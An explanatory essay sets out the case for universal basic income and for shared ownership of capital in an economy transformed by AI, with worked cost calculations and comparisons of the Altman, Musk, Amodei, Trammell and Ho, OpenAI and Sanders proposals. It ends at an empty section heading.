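# Universal basic income and abundance after artificial general intelligence: the case and the main objections

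## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every person, with no income test or work requirement. People have defended it for reasons unrelated to automation, such as ending poverty or sparing the poor the paperwork of welfare offices. Since about 2015, a defence based on artificial intelligence (AI) has become the best known. Several heads of technology companies and some economists expect AI to take over most paid work, and they think the wealth it creates could support everyone. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, speaks of a "universal high income", meaning a payment large enough for a comfortable life. In September 2026 he told reporters at the White House that AI and humanoid robots would most likely bring an "age of abundance" (Stanciuc, 2026, *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*).

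Behind such remarks lies a chain of five claims, each with serious opponents.

1. Machines come to do nearly all the work that people now do for pay. David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, expects AI to create new and better jobs for middle-skill workers and considers talk of mass joblessness defeatist, according to Quartz's *AI is coming for our jobs*.
2. Goods and services become nearly free. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect faster growth but also a new scarcity, because output would then depend on how many chips and robots exist.
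3. The state can raise the money for a universal income. The same three economists warn that owners have a reason to move their capital abroad unless countries coordinate.
4. The state will pay, and go on paying. The futurist Martin Ford, who favours UBI, told Quartz that persuading lawmakers to enact a tax-funded version would be "extraordinarily difficult".
5. People live well on the money. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics at MIT, likens UBI to the "bread and circuses" of Roman emperors, a handout that keeps the public quiet without giving it economic opportunity or political agency.

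The consequences depend on which of these claims is false. If Autor is right and people keep well-paid work, nobody needs a universal income for the reason Musk gives. If machines take the work and the state cannot or will not pay a universal income, people without assets have nothing to live on. The claims about money and politics therefore matter most if the claim about work is true.

### AGI, income shares and abundance

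Writers define "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) differently. Growiec and colleagues define it as AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and they cite papers arguing that existing models already qualify. The case for a universal income needs a stronger premise, because a model that passes every exam still cannot do physical work such as changing the sheets on a hospital bed. Growiec and colleagues use "transformative AI" for machines that, unaided, do every economically valuable task better than people. AGI in this argument means something close to that, namely AI that can do nearly all the work people do for pay, with robots for the physical part.

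Economists divide a country's income into the labour share, which people receive for working, and the capital share, which owners receive for what they own, such as companies, buildings, land and machines. In Growiec and colleagues' model, the labour share settles above zero as long as a few essential tasks still need humans, because those tasks become the scarce input to everything else. Once machines can do all the essential tasks, the labour share falls towards zero and the capital share rises towards the whole of income.

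That shift matters more because most people own little capital. Each person has only one brain to hire out, but a family can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to its children. Economists often measure such inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. For the United States, Growiec and colleagues cite a coefficient of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for ownership of publicly traded shares.

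Abundance is a state in which most goods and services cost very little relative to people's incomes. Low prices alone don't create it, because someone with no income can't buy even a one-cent loaf of bread. This is why people who predict abundance usually propose payments to individuals as well.

### A household without assets

In an invented economy, ten households together produce goods worth 100 a year. All ten do the same amount of work for the same pay, but one of them owns all the capital. When AGI arrives, the labour share falls from 50 per cent to 5 per cent. The table shows the result if output stays the same and if it grows tenfold, with prices held constant throughout.

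| | Before AGI | After, output unchanged | After, output ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Income from work | 50 | 5 | 50 |
| Income from capital | 50 | 95 | 950 |
| Each household without assets | 5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| The household that owns the capital | 55 | 95.5 | 955 |

When the labour share falls to a tenth of its old level, a household without assets loses nine-tenths of its income if output is unchanged. Output must grow tenfold just for that household to be able to buy what it could before. Meanwhile, the owning household goes from having 11 times its neighbours' income to having 191 times. The neighbours will then probably be unable to afford things in fixed supply that both want, such as a house near the centre of town, even if tenfold growth has kept their pay the same.

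Suppose the state taxes capital income and pays every household the same sum. If output has not grown, bringing the nine back to an income of 5 requires a payment of 4.5 to each of the ten, or 45 in total, which is 47 per cent of capital income. If output has grown tenfold, a payment of 5 on top of wages doubles the income of the nine and costs 50 in total, about 5 per cent of capital income. Much of the optimism about a universal income rests on the second case, which requires growth of that size to arrive before wages disappear.

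### UBI and its relatives

The most widely used definition of basic income comes from the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN). According to BIEN's *About basic income*, it is a regular cash payment, not a one-off grant, and it goes to individuals, not to households. It is also universal and unconditional, with no means test and no requirement to work or to show willingness to work. BIEN leaves the amount and the source of the money open, but the Stanford philosopher Juliana Bidadanure, quoted in Quartz, counts a payment as UBI only if it is high enough for "a life free from economic insecurity". A scheme of $100 a month would meet BIEN's definition but not Bidadanure's, so two people arguing about whether UBI is affordable may have very different sums in mind. According to Growiec and colleagues, no country has yet adopted a permanent UBI.

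A negative income tax is the policy closest to a universal basic income. The state pays the full amount only to someone with no income, and reduces it as earnings rise until it reaches zero. A London School of Economics blog post describes a scheme that offered a single person up to $16,989 a year, less half of any earnings. Someone earning $10,000 would get $11,989, and someone earning $33,978 would get nothing. A couple could get at most $24,027, much less than two single payments. The scheme doesn't meet BIEN's definition because the payment depends both on earnings and on whom the recipient lives with.

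UBI and a negative income tax can leave a person with the same income. A single person who receives an unconditional $16,989, earns $10,000 and pays 50 per cent tax on those earnings ends the year with $21,989, the same as under the negative income tax. The two designs differ in timing and administration. UBI is paid first, without anyone checking the recipient's circumstances, and the tax office recovers part of it later. A negative income tax requires the state to know a person's income before it can pay the right amount, which is awkward when that income changes from month to month.

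Means-tested aid goes only to people whose income or savings fall below a limit, often on condition that they look for a job. The Stanford Basic Income Lab's *What is Basic Income?* uses "guaranteed income" for regular, unconditional cash that goes to particular residents. Most American trials that newspapers describe as tests of UBI are tests of guaranteed income. Mureithi's *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (2026) describes the best known, in which the research organisation OpenResearch gave about 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. That trial could not test the effects of paying everyone in a country and funding the payments.

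Free public services, such as state schools or tax-funded health care, provide services directly instead of the money to buy them. BIEN's definition excludes them, along with vouchers. Public services also compete with UBI for the same revenue. Acemoglu calls it a "terrible idea" to replace all other social welfare with a universal payment, because people with severe illnesses could lose care so that billionaires could receive a cheque. This objection is strong against a UBI that replaces everything else, but much weaker against one added to existing services, which costs more.

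### What $1,000 a month would cost today

American debates about basic income often use the figure of $1,000 a month. Andrew Yang proposed that sum as a "Freedom Dividend" when running for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2019 and 2020, as BIEN notes. The US Census Bureau estimated in *Estimates of the Total Resident Population* (2026) that 269,763,509 residents were aged 18 and over on 1 July 2025. Paying each of them $12,000 a year would have a gross annual cost of $3.24 trillion, or $4.10 trillion if children received the same amount.

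The federal government spent $7.40 trillion and collected $5.40 trillion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, according to Reuters' *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). The adult-only payment would equal 44 per cent of that spending and 60 per cent of that revenue. It would exceed the combined cost of the two largest programmes, Social Security at nearly $1.7 trillion and Medicare at almost $1.1 trillion (Harring, *U.S. budget deficit swells to almost $2 trillion for fiscal 2026*, 2026). Borrowing the whole amount would raise the annual deficit from $1.99 trillion to about $5.2 trillion.

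These figures are correct but misleading on their own, because recipients would pay much of the money back in tax. Suppose five adults earn nothing, $20,000, $40,000, $60,000 and $180,000, and each receives $12,000, for a gross cost of $60,000. To pay for it, the state adds a flat tax of 20 per cent on all earnings, which raises exactly $60,000 if nobody changes how much they work. The adult earning $60,000 pays $12,000 and receives $12,000, so breaks even. The three poorer adults gain $12,000, $8,000 and $4,000. The richest pays $36,000 and receives $12,000, a loss of $24,000. That $24,000 is the net cost, the amount transferred from one person to others, and it is two-fifths of the gross cost. The fraction for the United States would depend on which tax funded the payments and how American incomes are distributed.

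Acemoglu objects to this circulation, arguing that governments should avoid paying money to the same people they collect it from, because the tax needed to fund the gross sum falls on everyone. All five adults keep 20 cents less of each extra dollar they earn, including the one for whom the payment and the tax cancel out, and some of them may decide to work less. The negative income tax has the same problem, since reducing the payment as earnings rise acts as a tax. It limits that reduction to people with low earnings, but they face a steep rate, 50 per cent in the scheme above.

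The same example of five adults also shows why the choice of tax matters more for inequality than the payment does. Before the reform, the richest adult has $180,000 more than the poorest. Giving each adult $12,000 leaves that gap unchanged, while the tax narrows it to $144,000. Growiec and colleagues show more generally that an equal payment by itself leaves the variance of incomes unchanged, although some other measures, such as the Gini coefficient, shift slightly. If AGI moved most income from wages to ownership, a tax on wages would raise little, so the tax would have to fall on capital.

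### From Keynes to the technology executives

Thomas Paine proposed a lump sum for every citizen in 1797, funded by a tax on inherited land, but universal payments were not linked to machines until the twentieth century. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), Keynes thought that farming, mining and manufacture might soon need only a quarter of the accustomed human effort. He warned of "technological unemployment", which arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He looked forward to a life of leisure after that, but proposed no universal payment. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) held that "cybernation", the union of the computer with the self-regulating machine, was breaking the link between jobs and incomes, so that the economy could produce almost without limit while people without wages could not buy the output.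 It asked the United States to guarantee every individual and family an adequate income as a matter of right. The committee took an unemployment rate of 5.5 per cent as a sign of permanent exclusion, but within two years the rate had fallen below 4 per cent. Martin Luther King Jr. called for a guaranteed income in 1967, chiefly to abolish poverty. Altman (2016) revived the argument about machines in *Basic Income*. Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator and now head of OpenAI, offered to fund a five-year study and predicted some national version of the payment as technology eliminated traditional jobs and created "massive new wealth". Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook supported the idea in 2017. Rajan (2026), in *On UBI, UBW, and UEW*, collects similar statements and follows Altman's later move towards giving people a share of ownership. By 2026 Dario Amodei,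 who heads the AI company Anthropic, was writing that income support such as UBI would probably become necessary if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, as Knight (2026) reports in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz, long cautious about basic income, had also said that the question deserved serious consideration because of AI, according to Mureithi (2026) in *AI, the Future of Work*. Some older supporters of basic income distrust their new allies. Mureithi warns that powerful companies could use a guaranteed payment to win public acceptance of the disruption while ownership stays in a few hands.

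## The case for abundance and a universal income

Sam Altman put numbers to the argument in March 2021, twenty months before his company released ChatGPT. Moore's Law describes how, for decades, computer chips became about twice as powerful for the same price every two years. In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) asked readers to imagine the prices of housing, education, food and clothing halving every two years, and he proposed a tax that would give every American adult a share of the new wealth. Elon Musk and Dario Amodei have since proposed their own versions, which differ on who should pay, how much and when.

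### Why prices would fall

Altman writes that people can become richer if they get more money or if the things they buy get cheaper. In the two decades before 2021, televisions, computers and entertainment became cheaper in the United States, while housing, health care and higher education became much more expensive. Altman concedes that redistribution alone fails if those costs keep soaring, so his case depends on falling prices as well as payments.

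He expects AI to lower prices because labour is the main cost at many stages of production. A builder's bill covers the bricklayer's wages, and the price of the bricks covers the wages of the people who dug the clay, fired the kiln and drove the lorry. Suppose a house costs $300,000 excluding land, made up of $120,000 for the crew, $150,000 for materials and $30,000 for equipment. If robots did the crew's work for a tenth of the cost, the price would fall to $192,000. If two-thirds of the materials bill is also wages, and robots cut those by the same proportion, the price would fall further, to $102,000.

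Altman gives an extreme example of this, in which robots build a house on land the buyer already owns, using solar power and materials mined and refined on the spot. The house would then cost little more than renting the robots, and the rent would fall too if other robots made them.

The buyer in this example already owns the land, but Altman expects land to rise in value faster than it has in the past, because it is one of the few assets nobody can make more of. Someone who rents a flat in a city would therefore gain much less from cheap construction than someone who owns an empty plot.

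### The American Equity Fund

Altman would tax companies and land, which he expects to hold most of the wealth, because a tax on wages would raise less and less. Each year, companies above a certain valuation would give 2.5 per cent of their market value, in shares, to an "American Equity Fund", and owners of private land would pay it 2.5 per cent of the land's value in dollars. Every citizen over 18 would receive a yearly distribution of dollars and shares to use however they liked.

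Altman put the value of US companies at $50 trillion and of private land at $30 trillion, and assumed that both would double within a decade. He then reduced these values by 15 per cent, because a yearly tax on an asset lowers what buyers will pay for it.

| | Altman's sum, for about 2031 | 2026 values | 2026 values, doubled by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | $100 trillion | $98 trillion | $196 trillion |
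| Private land | $60 trillion | $30 trillion | $60 trillion |
| Total after a 15 per cent fall | $136 trillion | $109 trillion | $218 trillion |
| Yearly tax at 2.5 per cent | $3.4 trillion | $2.7 trillion | $5.4 trillion |
| Adults | 250 million | 270 million | 270 million |
| Payment per adult per year | $13,600 | $10,100 | $20,200 |

Altman rounds his result to about $13,500. The two right-hand columns apply his method to later figures in a new calculation that he has not endorsed. They scale his company total by the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, which was about 3,960 when he published and 7,783 in September 2026, according to *Elon Musk Wanted Trillions Cut From Washington* (Barrington, 2026). They keep land at Altman's 2021 value for lack of a comparable recent estimate, and each extra $10 trillion in land value would add about $790 per adult. The adult count is from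 the Census Bureau and includes non-citizens, whom Altman's plan excludes, so the calculated payments are slightly too low.

Companies have nearly doubled in value in half the time Altman allowed, but the fund would still pay only about $840 a month at 2026 values. His calculation also includes every US company, although the tax would exempt the smaller ones.

Altman's figure of 15 per cent for the fall in prices looks too small. Suppose a plot earns its owner $5,000 a year and sells for $100,000, a return of 5 per cent. With a 2.5 per cent tax on its value, a buyer who still wants a 5 per cent return will pay only $66,667, because the tax takes $1,667 of the income and leaves $3,333. If the prices of all companies and land fell by a third like this, Altman's $13,600 would drop to about $10,700. Prices would fall less if investors accepted lower returns because they had nowhere better to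 put their money.

In Altman's calculation, each adult gets $8,500 in shares and $5,100 in dollars, since only the land tax raises cash. A person with no other income would have to sell most of the shares to live, probably to someone richer, and ownership would gradually return to the people who had it before. The value of the shares would also rise and fall with the market. SpaceX reached a value of $2.6 trillion within days of its stock-market listing in June 2026 and had dropped to $1.6 trillion by late July, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*.

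Altman still wants shares because companies can disguise profits, postpone them or move them abroad, whereas a levy in shares takes part of the company itself. Recipients would also gain when the companies did well. A sole owner would keep 97.5 per cent of a company after one year of the levy, about 78 per cent after ten and about half after 27, so Altman insists that the rate stay far below companies' average growth.

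He considers several ways companies might avoid the tax. A company might move its headquarters abroad, so he would base its liability on the share of its revenue that comes from America. It might stay off the stock market, so large private companies would build up a tax debt to settle when they list, or in cash if they stay private too long. He thinks a bigger problem is that companies might pay money out to shareholders instead of investing it, which would lower the market value being taxed.

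The full 2.5 per cent would apply only once GDP had grown by 50 per cent from the day the law passed, with small payments starting sooner. This makes the plan easier to accept, because owners would pay the tax out of their gains. An owner whose $1 million of shares had grown with the economy to $1.5 million would pay $37,500 a year and still be far better off than at the start. Altman notes that the US economy took 13 years to grow by 50 per cent to its 2019 level, but he expects AI to make growth extremely rapid. At 10 per cent a year, the economy would grow by 50 per cent in a little over four years. But Altman's figure includes inflation. After inflation, output rose by only about a quarter between 2006 and 2019. A law that used the same measure could bring in the full tax after a burst of inflation, even if people were no richer.

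Even $13,500 is too little to live on comfortably at today's prices. Altman argues that it will buy much more once technology has lowered costs. If everything halved in price every two years, prices would halve five times in ten years, and $13,500 would buy what $432,000 buys now. If prices halved only once in the decade, it would buy what $27,000 buys now. How far prices fall therefore matters far more to recipients than the tax rate does.

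### Musk's universal high income

Musk promises more, and sooner. In a 2023 conversation with Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, he contrasted "universal high income" with basic income (Hilotin, *Elon Musk*, 2026). In November 2025 he told an investment forum in Washington that work would be optional within 10 to 20 years (Fortune, 2025). On 17 April 2026 he posted that federal cheques were the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI, and that output would outrun the money supply, preventing inflation. Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* includes the full post and opposes the idea. In June he wrote that it would be better "just to send money directly to the people from the Treasury" (The American Bazaar, 2026).

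Musk explained his reasoning in July in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026). He defined an economy as the production of goods and services. He said AI can already do much of the thinking this requires, and humanoid robots would do the physical work. He expects AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. Vast numbers of robots directed by such AI would, in his view, create a "quasi-infinite economy", because output would no longer depend on how many people worked. He had already told Peter Diamandis, on the podcast Moonshots (2026), that AI and robots would eventually "saturate all human desire".

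At the White House he used medicine as his example, promising everyone in the world better care than he gets himself. The reasoning is strong. Good surgeons are scarce because each takes many years to train and can operate on only one patient at a time. A program that had learned to perform surgery could run in thousands of robots at once, including in countries with few surgeons.

According to Stanciuc, when a reporter called out that people without a job would not get this care, Musk replied that jobs had always changed and recalled buildings full of people who calculated bank interest by hand. This reply fits badly with his forecast. Those clerks could find other work because computers were better than them only at arithmetic, whereas Musk told The Economist that AI would do "any job" better than any person. He accepted the interviewer's point that humanoid robots could not yet do assembly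 work.

Barrington points out that Musk has given no amount, eligibility rules, source of funding or timetable. If "high" meant $60,000 a year for each of 270 million adults, the payments would cost $16.2 trillion a year, three times what the federal government collected in fiscal 2026. Only a far larger economy could pay that, and Musk argues that AI will create one. But he also predicts that money "won't matter" in 2036, while conceding that people will need it "between now and then". On that view, the payments matter most before robots have made goods plentiful, which is also when a high income is hardest to afford.

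### Amodei's conditional case

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues for income support only if other measures fail. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he calls lasting job loss undesirable and dangerous, and asks governments to try to prevent it. He wants them to collect better data on jobs that AI displaces, and then to pay for measures that keep people employed. One is wage insurance. A worker who lost an $80,000 job and took another at $50,000 would receive the $30,000 difference, which makes starting a new career less painful. Other measures include tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs, grants for training, and help with matching workers to jobs. Anthropic published a policy framework on displacement along with the essay.

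Amodei would turn to long-term income support only if displacement is large and permanently lowers the demand for labour. In that case, he expects "a significant fraction of the labor force" to need it, and he names UBI as one possible mechanism. He would fund it by taxing the relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax. In the United States, owners owe that tax when they sell an asset at a profit, so an owner who never sold would pay nothing, whereas Altman's levy would take some of their shares every year.

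Governments have long assumed that growth is fragile, so taxing the successful to help the poor slows it. Amodei suspects that powerful AI may change this. If AI does most thinking better than people and helps to build better AI, growth could become fast and hard to stop, while AI pushes people out of work. He imagines an economy stuck in "hypergrowth" and "hyper-inequality", where the main task would be to share the gains and growth would supply the money.

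The argument depends on growth and job loss happening at the same time. If AI replaced many workers but raised output only modestly, for instance because factories and power stations took years to build, people would need support before the tax base had grown. Amodei does not discuss this case, though his measures to slow job loss would help. Earlier technologies created new work as they destroyed old jobs, which is the usual reason for optimism, but he thinks AI may move too quickly, and copy too much of what human minds do, for that to happen again.

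### AI as a common inheritance

Altman, Musk and Amodei all run companies that stand to profit from AI, but the idea also has supporters outside the industry. Jason Stockwood, the British investment minister, has called for a basic income to cushion people who lose their jobs to AI, according to Rogelberg (2026). More than 1,000 people have signed The AI Pledge for Humanity, including the Nobel laureate economist Vernon Smith, Andrew Yang and Martin Ford. Signatories promise to put some of their AI earnings toward the cause, though the pledge doesn't specify an amount.

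The signatories also justify the payment by arguing that everyone helped to make AI and so has a claim on what it earns. Developers trained AI on what people had written, drawn, composed and filmed, and relied on discoveries that taxpayers had funded. The signatories call UBI "the rightful dividend from our shared technological inheritance". An equal payment would be a rough way to honour everyone's claim, since nobody can work out how much one person's emails or photographs contributed.

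The argument resembles Thomas Paine's case for a payment funded by inherited land. Altman reasons similarly about land, citing Henry George, the nineteenth-century American economist who wanted to tax land values. A plot gains value from the railway, shops and companies that other people put around it, so Altman thinks it fair for the owner to share that value.

An advantage of the inheritance argument over Musk's and Amodei's is that it does not depend on mass unemployment. If people helped build AI, they have a claim on its profits whether or not they keep their jobs. The signatories say UBI was already a good idea before AI, and that AI has made it urgent.

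The argument is weakest where it moves from saying that people contributed to AI to saying that they own a share of it. Engineers use mathematics that other people worked out, and they do not pay those people's descendants a dividend. The signatories reply that AI, unlike a textbook, "displaces" the people whose work went into it. That is a stronger reason to compensate the people who lose by it than to pay everyone equally. Much of the training material also came from people outside the United States, so the argument supports a worldwide dividend rather than one only for Americans.

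In a passage that Knight quotes, Robert Reich, a former US labour secretary, appeals to the companies' own interest, arguing that AI leaders need a public with enough money to buy what AI produces. This is less persuasive than it sounds, because a company that pays $100 in tax so that customers can spend $100 on its products still has to pay to make them, so it ends up worse off. Each company would also prefer the others to pay, and owners could earn money by selling to one another.

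### Ownership, politics and motivation

Altman wants to spread ownership more widely. He thinks people who hold shares will want the country's companies to grow, and will argue less about how to divide what already exists. Knight reports that by May 2026 he no longer believed fixed cash payments alone would be enough. Musk would leave ownership much as it is. When The Economist asked him about giving ordinary Americans shares, he answered that SpaceX's listing had let the public buy a piece of the company, but this doesn't help people with no money to invest. He keeps more than 80 per cent of the votes in SpaceX. He expects to pay "many trillions in tax", but also expects taxation to become "somewhat irrelevant" along with money. Amodei would mainly tax the owners, though he also mentions universal capital accounts, which would give people assets of their own.

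Altman is the most confident about the politics. He predicts that the payments will be so popular that politicians who adopt them early will become popular too, and recalls how quickly Franklin Roosevelt built a safety net during the Depression. He fears that voters will keep awarding themselves more, so he wants a constitutional amendment to limit the tax. Musk expects a "bumpy road". When Diamandis asked him on Moonshots how to get universal high income instead of social unrest, Musk predicted that both would happen.

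Musk also thinks it unlikely that people will still be in charge in ten years, and compares humans with chimpanzees in a world run by people. He hopes AI will have good values and care about humanity. In that case the income would ultimately depend on the goodwill of machines, and voters could do little if the payments stopped. Amodei warns that neither governments nor companies can safely have sole control of such powerful AI and that each needs checks. He also worries that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI changes a great deal in that time.

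The three men also differ on what people would do all day. Altman expects new jobs, many of them worth little in today's economic terms, and more time for family, art, nature and good causes. Musk compares future work to growing vegetables that a friend may enjoy even though the shop sells better ones. In January 2026, however, he wondered whether people who got everything they wanted would like that future, since their jobs would no longer matter (Fortune, 2026). Amodei considers meaning and purpose more important in the end than money. He is optimistic that people will find them, since people still devote their lives to chess although machines play it better. He does not think policy can supply a purpose, but he thinks it can slow the loss of jobs and support people financially while they look for one.

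## The case for giving people ownership instead of income

Altman's 2021 plan mixed cash with shares, and by 2026 he had moved further towards shares. He told The Atlantic that his belief in basic income had weakened and that "collective ownership" interested him more, according to JBizNews' *Sam Altman Put $14M Into Studying Universal Basic Income*. Weeks, in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, quotes him as open to ownership "in compute or in equities or something else". The idea goes back at least to 2017, when he suggested that the United States could give its citizens equity, as a company does its staff. Payments would start at a few hundred dollars a person each year and could eventually total 10 to 20 per cent of GDP, according to nishio's notes on *American Equity*.

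Ownership gives people more control than a cash payment does. Someone who lives on a government payment depends on the government's decision to keep sending it, whereas a shareholder has a legal claim on a company's profits and usually a vote on its decisions. Some also object that a fixed payment does not grow with the economy, but a government could solve that without distributing shares by tying the payment to capital income.

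### Five degrees of control

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, rank the main proposals by how much control over capital each would give people. They compare the proposals as different uses of the same share of GDP, leaving aside how much money the state raises.

| Proposal | What people receive | Who controls companies and machines |
|---|---|---|
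| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners | The owners |
| Universal basic income | Cash from the state | Private owners, whom an elected government can tax and regulate |
| Public wealth fund | Cash or services financed by the fund's returns | The state, to the extent of its shareholding |
| Universal basic capital | Shares or other assets of their own | Citizens, through their votes as shareholders |
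| Universal basic capital with off switches | Equipment that each owner can direct or shut down | Citizens, directly |

If an AI company moves its headquarters abroad, a government that funds a basic income by taxing the company may lose much of that revenue. A public wealth fund that owns 10 per cent of the company, or citizens who together own that share, would still receive 10 per cent of any dividend.

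The off switches are the most extreme version of this idea. Workers can stop production by striking, and in an economy that no longer needs workers, owners who could shut down a machine would have a similar power. Trammell and Ho concede that the idea sounds cartoonish and that building destruction mechanisms into critical infrastructure would be immensely risky. It is harder to say whether any form of ownership would protect people politically.

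The ordering is only approximate. A public fund that held a large stake and voted its shares as citizens wished might influence companies more than millions of small shareholders who never voted. Universal basic services, meaning free public provision of all basic needs including food and housing, differ from the other proposals in what people receive, and a public fund can pay for them. Norway spends its fund's returns on public services, while Alaska pays its residents a dividend.

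The United States already has a small version of universal basic capital. In 2025 Congress created "Trump Accounts", which give newborns $1,000 to invest. The investor Brad Gerstner had promoted the idea as a capitalist alternative to UBI, with balances that could reach $1 million by age 50, according to TBPN Digest's *Brad Gerstner makes the case for Invest America* (2025). The government's $1,000 would grow to only about $29,000 in 50 years at a return of 7 per cent, so the rest would have to come from families, employers and donors. An account opened at birth also would not help a 45-year-old who loses a job to AI.

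### Why not let people buy shares with cash?

Anyone who received a large enough universal income could buy shares with part of it. Trammell and Ho compare the choice between giving people income and giving them capital to the old argument over whether to give poor families cash or food stamps, and they give three reasons why a state might still hand out capital.

People given an income may save too little or invest badly. They are used to living on wages, and they may trust the state to support them forever. But if the state does keep paying, spending the whole cheque is not a mistake. This argument for ownership is therefore most convincing to people who doubt that the payments will last.

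If people sell their shares, the resulting concentration of ownership can also harm those who had no part in the sales. Trammell and Ho imagine a world of self-replicating drones in which the richest people could turn their wealth into political power. One family that sells its shares to a billionaire changes almost nothing, but if 100 million families do so, the billionaire may control the economy. No family can prevent this by keeping its own shares, which is an argument for limiting sales.

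A state fund could also be large enough to invest, on everyone's behalf, in the many private companies that accept money only from large investors. It could study how to vote its shares, which is not worth the time of someone who owns a few hundred dollars' worth.

The last two reasons favour different designs. Economies of scale favour one large public fund, but such a fund gives whoever runs it a great deal of power. Giving people their own shares avoids that danger but loses the economies of scale.

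### Compute for everyone and a public wealth fund

Altman has also suggested a "universal basic compute". He told the All-In podcast that each person might get a slice of a future AI model's computing capacity to use, resell or donate, TechSpot reported. Compute is capital, but people would own a right to use it, not the machines. Those who needed money for rent would have to sell their slice, and their income would depend on its price. If AI companies kept adding data centres, a fixed number of computing hours would lose value, while a fixed percentage of all capacity would hold its value better because it would grow with the total.

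AI companies would also benefit from such schemes, since people given cash could choose not to spend it on AI. In 2026 OpenAI compared access to AI with literacy and electricity, according to The Decoder. Tech Policy Press objected that governments would be subsidising the company's product.

In April 2026 OpenAI made a larger proposal, a "Public Wealth Fund" that would hold long-term investments in AI companies and in the many other companies that adopt AI. The fund could pay the returns directly to citizens, including those who own no shares today. Gardels, who quotes the passage in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, says the richest tenth of Americans own 93 per cent of equities. OpenAI left policymakers and AI companies to decide where the fund's first money would come from. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its ideas as "early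 and exploratory".

*OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) reports that in July Altman raised the idea of each leading AI company giving 5 per cent of its equity to the government. Legis1 values 5 per cent of OpenAI at about $42.6 billion. If a fund paid out 5 per cent of that each year, every American would get about $6. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) cites a later newspaper report that Altman had privately rejected the plan.

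### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time tax on AI companies, payable in new shares, that would give a government-owned fund half of each company. A company with 100 million shares, for example, would issue another 100 million to the fund. The company would pay no cash, but its existing owners would then hold only half of it.

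The tax would cover companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, the chips and computers inside them, advanced robots or large AI models. New companies would owe it once they passed that threshold. A company that also did other business, such as Google, would have 90 days to separate its AI operations from the rest.

Each year Congress could spend 5 per cent of the fund's average market value on direct payments, health care, education and housing. Senator Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a direct payment could start at more than $1,000 a person. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, which comes to about $1,020 for each of the country's roughly 342 million residents, or $85 a month. Paying that amount would leave nothing for health care, education or housing.

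In his 2021 plan, Altman promised each adult about $13,600, but the two plans would pay out the same fraction of the companies' value. Five per cent of a half is 2.5 per cent, the rate of Altman's yearly levy. The payments differ because Altman would tax all large companies and private land.

| | Altman's 2021 plan, for about 2031 | Sanders's bill | A 5 per cent gift from the same AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
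| Value covered | $136 trillion | $14 trillion | $14 trillion |
| Share of that value paid out each year | 2.5 per cent | 2.5 per cent | 0.25 per cent |
| Total each year | $3.4 trillion | $350 billion | $35 billion |
| Per adult each year | $13,600 | $1,300 | $130 |

The Sanders fund would have to be worth about $65 trillion, nine times its estimated value, to pay every adult $1,000 a month. For now, the bill would add to people's income but not replace a wage.

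The tax would also make it expensive for AI companies to raise money by selling shares. Whenever a company issued new shares, it would have to give the state an equal number free. Suppose a company is worth $200 billion, half owned by the state and half by private investors, and it sells new shares for $20 billion. The company is then worth $220 billion, of which the state owns $110 billion and the new investors $20 billion. The original private owners are left with $90 billion, down from $100 billion, so they have lost 50 cents for every dollar raised. AI companies would have a strong reason to borrow instead, or to build less.

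The bill has made no progress since June. BillTrack50 (2026) listed Sanders as its only sponsor and its referral to the Senate Finance Committee as the last action. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, Sanders would have to introduce it again. According to Munis's *Make AI work for ordinary people* (2026), Altman met Sanders in June and agreed that the public should own part of AI companies, but refused to support a 50 per cent stake.

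Companies or their shareholders may also challenge the law's constitutionality, according to *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The report does not specify the grounds, but one likely argument is that the levy takes private property without the compensation that the Fifth Amendment requires. Particle News reports that experts expect a lawsuit of that kind. The law professors whose idea Sanders adopted reply that the levy is a tax, and that taxes need not be in cash. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. The precedent supports payment in kind, but a state's claim on some of a packer's empty shells is very different from a federal claim on half of a company.

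### The state as owner and regulator

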